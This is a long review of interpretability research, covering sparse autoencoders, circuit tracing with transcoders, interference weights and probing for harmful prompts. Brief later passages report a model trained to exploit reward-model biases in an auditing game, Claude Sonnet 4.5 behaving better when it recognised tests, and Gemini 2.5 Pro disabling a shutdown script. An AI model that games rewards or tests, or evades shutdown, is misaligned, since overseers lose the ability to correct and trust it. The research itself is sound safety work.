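A good method should give worse results on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations. A language model described a sample of latents and used each description to judge whether tokens were correctly marked as activating the latent.

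In many settings, especially with the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred.

The likely reason is that a random network processes the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a latent for "the" even in a network that has learned no English. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens activated each latent. In the random networks, latents activated on only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks they activated on more varied tokens in later layers. SAEs therefore do find something in trained networks that random ones lack, which Heap and colleagues don't deny, but the usual scores don't measure it.

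In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values. Another let them change but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the encoder at random values. These SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge.

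The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot of freedom when there are over 70,000 directions. The result is still a problem for anyone who takes a high score as proof that an SAE has found the model's features.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, all four types of SAE they tried explained 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. The test was hard, because by the compressed sensing formula, 20 active features out of 3,200 need roughly 100 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Recovery was still possible, since TopK recovered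 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because a standard analysis made a great many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper describes a similar result in a randomly weighted version of BERT, an early language model. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and a probe could partly predict this.

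Correcting for the number of comparisons rules out the salmon result and probably BERT's correlations, but not patterns that are far stronger than chance and just as strong in a random network. The paper therefore recommends testing each finding against networks that lack the supposed mechanism, such as random or partly trained ones, and reporting the uncertainty. Several incompatible explanations may still fit equally well.

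### Features that aren't single directions

The tests described so far rely on the assumption that a model's features are directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In a 2024 account, Olah divided the hypothesis into two claims, that a model represents several features together by adding their directions and that it represents a stronger feature by adding more of that feature's direction.

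Days of the week are the best-known counterexample to the idea that each feature has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that Mistral 7B arranges the seven days in order around a circle. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted from Monday towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted towards Tuesday, so the model also used the space between the days.

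An SAE could represent the days with seven latents, but a list of those latents wouldn't show that the days form a cycle. The problem is worse for a feature that can take any position on a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1, every position is equally common, and the SAE can use one latent at a time. The squared error is then at most 0.19 with seven evenly spaced latents and at most 0.05 with fourteen. However large the dictionary, adding latents can reduce the error by splitting the circle further. Rotating all the latents by ten degrees leaves the average error unchanged, so there is no reason to expect SAEs trained with different seeds to learn the same latents.

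Curved features could therefore explain both splitting and instability. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (a manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent). As Gerasimov and colleagues summarise it, a concept that occupies several dimensions can have several valid SAE decompositions, so SAEs trained with different seeds should be expected to differ. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published several papers on this geometry in May 2026, including one on steering models along manifolds.

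The weekday circle is now in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines it in Llama-3.1-8B, partly with 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." These prompts help distinguish a continuous ring from a mixture of separate days. On a ring of radius 1, the point halfway between Monday and Wednesday is Tuesday. The average of Monday and Wednesday lies in the same direction from the centre but only 0.62 away. If uncertainty moves activations inwards like this, the model may be mixing separate days.

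### One vector, four tasks

A circle still fits a loose version of the hypothesis, because a linear probe can read a day's position from two directions. Hewitt (2026) goes further in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* and argues against both parts of Olah's account.

His experiments use steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He trained a single vector that steers a language model towards one of four tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. If strength measured only how much of a feature is present, adding more of the vector should produce more of the same behaviour. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

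Hewitt searched for these vectors, so one objection is that the model may never produce anything like them by itself. He replies that vectors from SAEs, or from averages of activations, are no more natural, and that trained vectors steer better. A critic who thinks the distinction matters would need to define "natural" and show that the definition excludes his examples.

This challenge is fair, because the experiments show how a network responds to unusual inputs, and a network could respond strangely to those while using ordinary directions for its own features. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. In 2024, Lewis Smith made a related distinction between the strong claim that all features are linear and the weak claim that some are, and Hewitt's results are compatible with the weak one. The objection still has some force, because the results make steering less convincing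 as evidence of what a latent means. Even the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration may not have shown a stronger version of what that latent normally does.

### Better training and more modest aims

Several of these problems come from the training objective, so people who still want to use SAEs have tried to change it. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, train nested dictionaries together. The first group of latents must rebuild the activations alone, and so must each larger group that contains it. If the L latent is in the first group and the lion latent isn't, the L latent has to stay active on "lion", because nothing else in the first group can supply the L direction.

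This removes some of the incentive for absorption, but it doesn't guarantee that the latents are the right ones. Matryoshka SAEs were among the three types that recovered only 7–9% of the artificial features. However, that test didn't measure their main strength, which is reducing absorption, because its features occurred independently and had no hierarchy that could lead to absorption.

To reduce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Stability helps researchers repeat a study, but SAEs trained with the same objective can all have the same flaw, so a latent that appears in every run may still have absorbed another feature.

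Others accept that dictionaries are imperfect and claim less for them. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. A flawed dictionary can still help researchers find something real. For example, Leask and colleagues mention a cluster of GPT-2 latents that together reproduced the weekday cycle, even though no single latent represented it. This is a good defence of SAEs for generating hypotheses that other methods can test, but it doesn't support the hope of checking a model's safety by reading a complete list of its features.

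### When an SAE can recover the features

Features are identifiable if only one set of them fits the data, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input almost never contains more than one feature, an SAE with enough latents has a unique solution that recovers every feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown. It proves that the smallest set of features that accounts for the data is identifiable, under conditions that include a limit on how many features each data point contains and at least as many data points as features.

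*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the standard guarantees of recovery require, for example, that no two directions be too similar, and that researchers don't know whether trained SAEs meet such conditions. Even if an SAE has the correct directions, working out which ones are active is a hard problem, and the usual encoder may be too weak to solve it.

Recovery is most doubtful where the assumptions behind these results fail. "Lion" always occurs with "starts with L", which breaks the condition that features appear one at a time, however rare both are. SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used up to about 300 latents for an average token, again far from one at a time. The proofs also assume a list of separate directions, so they don't guarantee recovery of a feature that varies continuously around a circle.

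## Tracing circuits through a replacement model

Even a perfect dictionary of features would not show how a model gets from its input to its output. Suppose latents for "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" are all active when a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model may have derived the state first and then its capital, or it may have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, in which case the "Texas" latent did not affect the answer. The same three latents would be active either way, so researchers need to know which latents affect which to tell the two apart.

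SAEs are poorly suited to tracing circuits because each one describes the activations at one place in the network. An MLP layer usually sits between two such places, and a latent's effect there depends on what else is in the residual stream. For example, adding 3 to the weighted sum of a ReLU neuron raises its output by 3 if the sum was 2, but leaves the output at 0 if the sum was −5.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

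A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP layer. Like an SAE, it is a sparse network whose latents have encoder and decoder directions, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input. Latent A's contribution through the residual stream to latent B in a later layer is A's activation multiplied by the dot product of A's decoder direction and B's encoder direction. If the activation is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, A adds 2 to B's input.

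Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a method for following computations on a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Its latents read from the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latent activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

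Anthropic trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then its small commercial model. The largest transcoders had 10 million latents for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

A cross-layer transcoder shortens the explanation because each latent can write to several layers. Models often strengthen the same signal layer after layer, and with an ordinary transcoder each repetition appears as a separate step. For a prompt about which country goes with Copenhagen, one path ran through seven Copenhagen latents in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents in the first layer.

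However, the merged version can hide steps that really happen. In the ordinary transcoder's graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph showed none of this. The training objective encourages such merging. It adds a penalty of $\lambda\tanh(c\,\|W\|\,a)$ for each latent, where $a$ is the latent's activation and $W$ is all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose two layers each add a vector of length 1. With $c = 1$ and activations of 1, the penalty for two separate latents is $2\lambda\tanh(1)$, or about $1.52\lambda$. For a single latent that writes both vectors, it is $\lambda\tanh(\sqrt{2})$, or about $0.89\lambda$. Training therefore favours the single latent even if the model computed the second vector from the first.

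### Building a graph for one prompt

The method first replaces all the model's MLP layers with the transcoder and leaves the attention layers unchanged. The result is called the replacement model. Its most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest predictions. The 50% figure is for this research model, not for Haiku.

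A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a weak basis for explaining the original, so the researchers correct it for one prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, record how much each head attends to each token (its attention pattern), and hold these patterns fixed, along with the rescaling factors that normalise the stream. They then compare the transcoder's output with the true MLP output at every layer and token, and add the difference back as an error node. The repaired model gives exactly the original's output on this prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

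With attention and rescaling fixed, the input to each latent is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes between them, whether straight through the stream or by way of attention heads. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the possible outputs.

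Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose a "Texas" latent provides 20% of the input to the output "Austin". It also provides 40% of the input to a second latent, which promotes the word "Austin" and provides 50% of the output's input. The "Texas" latent's total influence on the output is then 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. The default pruning settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes roughly nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so researchers group latents with similar roles by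 hand into "supernodes".

Finally, researchers test the graph on the original model by suppressing or strengthening groups of latents and checking how the output changes. They often have to push latents well below zero to change the answer, perhaps because the latents capture only part of the mechanism. The procedure also guarantees some agreement between graph and experiment, because it holds MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, which blocks indirect effects before that layer. Changes in the model's answer are therefore better evidence for the graph than changes in nearby latents.

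### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku in a series of case studies. The first used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin" at 98% probability.

The researchers found several latents for Texas rather than one. These responded to particular subjects connected with the state, such as its law and government, and the researchers grouped them because only their connection to Texas seemed to matter on this prompt. Other groups represented "Dallas", "state" and "capital". Another group promoted the names of capitals in general in the output, and one more promoted "Austin".

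The graph had these main paths:

- The "Dallas" latents, with some help from "state", activated the "Texas" latents.
- The "capital" latents activated the ones for saying a capital.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together promoted "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" latents.
- A shortcut ran from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through Texas.

Haiku seems to have used both the two-step route and something like a memorised association. To test this, the researchers suppressed each group in turn. With the "Dallas" group suppressed, the most likely answers were Albany and Sacramento, at 34% and 33%, as if the model still had the information that the answer was a state capital, but not which state's. With the "capital" group suppressed, the most likely answer was Texas.

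They then collected latents from similar prompts about other places and put them in place of the Texas latents, leaving the word "Dallas" in the prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Replacement for Texas | Strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
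| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state. Suppressing "capital" made the model answer "Texas" instead of "Austin", so the state latents alone don't seem to determine the answer. This counts against the objection that the California latents simply promote the word "Sacramento". The last three swaps are less convincing because they use latents at eight times their usual strength, the kind of unnatural input that Hewitt warned about.

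### Rhymes and sums

In another case study, the researchers examined how Haiku writes a rhyming line. After a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changed the ending to "a powerful habit". In 25 other poems, the team injected latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. However, they found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have failed to capture the plan.

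For 36 + 59, the graph had two main routes. One estimated the size of the answer, with a latent for sums near 92. The other used the last digits, and its latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. Together they determined the answer, 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

There is a mathematical reason for the latents that recognise pairs of digits. Before its threshold, a latent's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Writing this total as $f(a,b)$ gives

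$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If a latent is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the latent's input must also be positive on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A latent therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the model needs an intermediate step.

The experiments mostly fitted this account. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 should have given 92. The same pair latent was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year 1995. Replacing it with the latent for two numbers ending in 9 changed the year to 1998.

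Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can plot a latent's activation for every pair of two-digit numbers. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled these latents from text examples alone. For example, they thought the latent for 6 + 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They suspect they miss much more when they label latents for vaguer subjects, such as refusing requests.

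### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues gave a rough personal estimate that the graphs provided satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those, they said, their account covers only a small fraction of the mechanism. The cases show that Haiku can plan a rhyme or take two steps to find a capital, but they don't show how often it does.

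Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more systematically on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, they removed each latent and measured the effect on later ones. The sizes of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. When they made the same change to the original model and the repaired replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

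Error nodes account for some of the failures. The Haiku transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%, even with an average of 235 active latents per token. In a request for malware disguised with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, so nobody could trace what led the model to refuse. This matters for safety because jailbreaks are often deliberately unusual.

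Fixed attention patterns cause a different kind of failure. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

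Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provided a partial solution. Before the final normalisation, a head's attention score is a product of two terms, one computed from the attending token and one from the token it attends to. If each token's activations are a sum of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents. For the multiple-choice question, the important heads favoured tokens with active "correct answer" latents. The team tested this by weakening those latents on the correct option and strengthening them on a wrong one.

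The new method has its own drawbacks. To track which heads carry information, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs at every layer, so the effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear. They also have no automatic way to find out why a head did not attend to the other options.

### From one prompt to the whole model

A graph for the Dallas prompt doesn't show what its latents do on other prompts. To see how general latents were, Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, even though many latents promoted the word. Two graphs can therefore represent the same mechanism with different latents, and a researcher who compares them may not notice that the mechanism is the same.

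Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let others build such graphs for models with public weights. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports a 64% transfer rate for early-layer latents in tests that swapped one entity for another, as in the Dallas and Oakland prompts. Late-layer latents were more specialised in promoting particular words. Parts of a graph may thus apply to related prompts, but they fall well short of describing what the model does on every input.

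The virtual weights between latents are the same for every prompt, so reading them could describe the whole model. They are the dot products of decoder and encoder directions. Ameisen and colleagues could understand most of the weights for addition, once they kept only latents that were active on sums. Elsewhere, many of the strongest connections made no sense. For example, a latent that promoted the names of games had large weights to latents with no clear relation to games.

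Some of these connections are probably a side effect of superposition. Suppose latent A writes to the stream along (1, 0) and latent B along (0.6, 0.8). Two later latents, A′ and B′, read along the same directions. Only the connections from A to A′ and from B to B′ are useful, and both have weight 1. But because the directions overlap, A also connects to B′, and B to A′, with weight 0.6. If B′ has a threshold of 0.7, A at strength 1 can't activate it alone, but the connection still appears in the weights. Connections like this, which do nothing useful or make the model worse, are called interference weights.

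Having the correct features wouldn't remove unwanted connections. A model with 4,096 latents and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million connections between them. If these all pass through a residual stream of 256 numbers, only about 2.1 million adjustable numbers determine them. The model can't set each connection separately, so improving one may create or strengthen unwanted ones.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that avoiding this problem was the main reason for studying one prompt at a time. On a given prompt most latents are inactive, and a connection from an inactive latent contributes nothing, however large its weight. The paper also shows in a toy model that useful and spurious weights can be similar in size, so one can't remove the spurious ones simply by discarding small weights.

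Ameisen and colleagues tried giving more weight to connections between latents that are often active together. This removed many of the strange connections to the games latent, but the approach is bad at finding inhibition. If one latent always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so an important connection scores zero.

### Spurious connections in a one-layer transformer

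In August 2026, Anthropic published *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), which reports the first direct measurements of interference weights in a trained transformer. The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents on the MLP layer of a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, about 331 million weights.

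In one example, the model had to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to the output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection doesn't involve the transcoder, so badly chosen latents can't have caused it.

The researchers gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that promotes token $j$, it is

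$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to the token. A large weight can have a tiny score if other parts of the model keep the token's probability near zero. With $s = 1$, a weight of 4 towards a token with probability 0.00001 scores about 0.00008, while a weight of 2 towards a token with probability 0.2 scores 0.32.

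Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when one removes the weight, so a negative score means the weight is harmful. If token $j$ is not the correct one, removing the weight changes the loss by

$$\log\!\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right).$$

This is negative whenever $s$ and $w$ are positive. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is therefore always harmful, since "utions" is never correct there. But it has very little effect, because it is around a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking those connections by effectiveness instead of size put sensible capitalised endings such as "T" and "E" at the top.

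Across the whole model, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective ones were mixed, so effectiveness doesn't cleanly separate useful connections from interference. It was still a good guide to which weights could be removed. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07.

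That would still leave about 50 million weights to understand in a tiny model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average, so many of the remaining connections aren't noise that a better filter could remove. A more lenient standard would be to keep enough weights for 90% of the total helpfulness. The researchers estimate that this would take about 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times as many as the original model has. The estimate comes from removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage.

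The researchers conclude that a readable account of the whole model will need both better components and a way to remove interference. For example, if the model groups tokens by language or part of speech, one connection between groups could replace thousands between individual tokens. They expect similar interference in circuits built from components of the weights.

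## Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders on a practical task

A dictionary of latents that is incomplete and partly wrong could still be good enough to use. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, such as working out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals, SAEs should already help with some easier task. They chose the task of detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful, because it has a clear score and people outside interpretability care about it.

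The DeepMind researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up accidental patterns. For example, if most of the harmful prompts in the training data end in a bracket, the probe may learn to detect brackets. A probe limited to a few SAE latents for concepts such as violence or danger should be less likely to do this.

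### Harmful prompts in disguise

The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts and put other harmful text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count its words. A prompt with a jailbreak counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked. This gave 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. The harder test used another 3,850 prompts from different collections, with different jailbreaks and disguises.

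The probes use activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The performance measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single latent were much worse. A probe that used about 20 latents could fit the training data and do almost perfectly on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

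Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, a probe trained on the reconstructions would rank about one pair in twenty wrongly, while a probe trained on the original activations would rank almost every pair correctly.

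Smith and colleagues suggest several other explanations. The dictionary may lack some of the directions that matter, as happened in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues. It may also have latents for accidental patterns, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not necessarily stop it from using those patterns. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. This last possibility is the most worrying for SAEs, because even with a perfect dictionary, a few latents would not be enough to describe what people want to detect.

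The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had helped the team clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before training the probes, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this result and partly because other groups had found similar problems. The researchers thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, and that neither SAEs nor related methods such as transcoders were likely to transform interpretability soon, though they didn't consider SAEs useless.

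### More probes and a steering benchmark

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard kinds of probe would improve results. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than with the standard probes alone.

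SAE probes had no average advantage over ordinary probes when training data was scarce or unreliable, although they had seemed more likely to help under those conditions. The team cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half the labels. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent for objects related to scientific experiments, which shows that at least some accidental patterns have latents. The probe improved when the researchers kept only the most relevant latent.

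*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough alternative for comparison.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering as well as detection. For each of the layers they studied in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept already had a latent assigned to it. In the steering test, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($a$), followed the instruction ($b$) and was fluent ($c$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

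$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. These are the averages for some of the methods:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
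| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Poor descriptions seem to explain most of the SAEs' trouble with detection, since choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But choosing it this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe, which was among the best at detection, was even worse at steering than the SAEs, so a direction that detects a concept well may control it poorly.

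Better labels may still help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Some latents are therefore good for steering, but a developer who needs to control a particular concept may not find a good latent for it, because the researchers chose the concepts partly by how well latents matched them.

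### Searching without a known target

In all of these comparisons, researchers already knew what they wanted to detect or control, so they could collect labelled examples and train a probe. An SAE needs no labelled examples, so its advantage should be greatest when nobody knows what to look for.

Anthropic ran an auditing game in 2025 that came closer to this situation. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models automatically score a model's answers during training, and they have biases that this model had learned to exploit. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour.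 The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and failed to find the objective.

The game is good evidence that it helps to have access to more than a model's outputs. It is weaker evidence for SAEs in particular, because the successful teams could combine them with other methods and, most importantly, search the training data.

Nanda and colleagues give another example of discovery, from a project on why language models make things up. The researchers came across latents that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question.

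SAEs were less useful when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Steering can have side effects, so some of the misbehaviour might not reflect what the model would do outside a test.

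SAEs are plausibly better at discovery than at detection. Controlled comparisons show that they are weak detectors, but the evidence that they are good at discovery comes mostly from individual successes. Simpler tools can also make discoveries. For example, Kantamneni's team found flaws in datasets by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. Research on SAEs continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new variant from its fellows programme.

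### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues on the DeepMind team explained why the team had changed its overall approach to interpretability. They had spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with few latents, but could not tell how much accuracy would be enough or what a smaller error would let them do. Reconstruction errors showed no sign of disappearing, and other parts of a network often compensated for an ablated one, which made experiments hard to interpret.

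AI models had also begun to show signs of deception and awareness of being tested, which researchers could study directly. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and gave particular weight to the possibility that human-level AI would arrive in two to five.

They proposed that researchers start from a goal for future AI systems and find a proxy task, which can be done on today's models and gives objective evidence of progress towards that goal. For example, an auditing game is a suitable proxy for finding hidden objectives in powerful models. Researchers would then try the simplest methods first, whether or not these involve looking inside the model.

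In one of the team's own cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and did not need to examine its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

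Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark but still miss real strategic deception.

The podcaster Robert Wiblin introduced a 2025 interview with Nanda by saying that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, replies that people have greatly exaggerated its death. Its author compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several of the programmer's wrong assumptions at once. The author also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will fail on a new kind of model.

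The essay argues that complete understanding is a precise enough goal to measure. One test is to replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and check whether the model still works. Another is to disable everything outside a proposed circuit. All existing methods score zero on the strictest versions of these tests. The author therefore suggests using weaker tests for now and gradually making them stricter, but a sceptic could take the zero scores as a sign that the goal is far away.

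One commenter on the essay objected that complete understanding is impossible because models contain too much detail about the world for a person to hold in mind. The commenter argued that even a complete answer to one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it, and asked how researchers' work differs from pragmatic interpretability if they settle for answers that are probably right.

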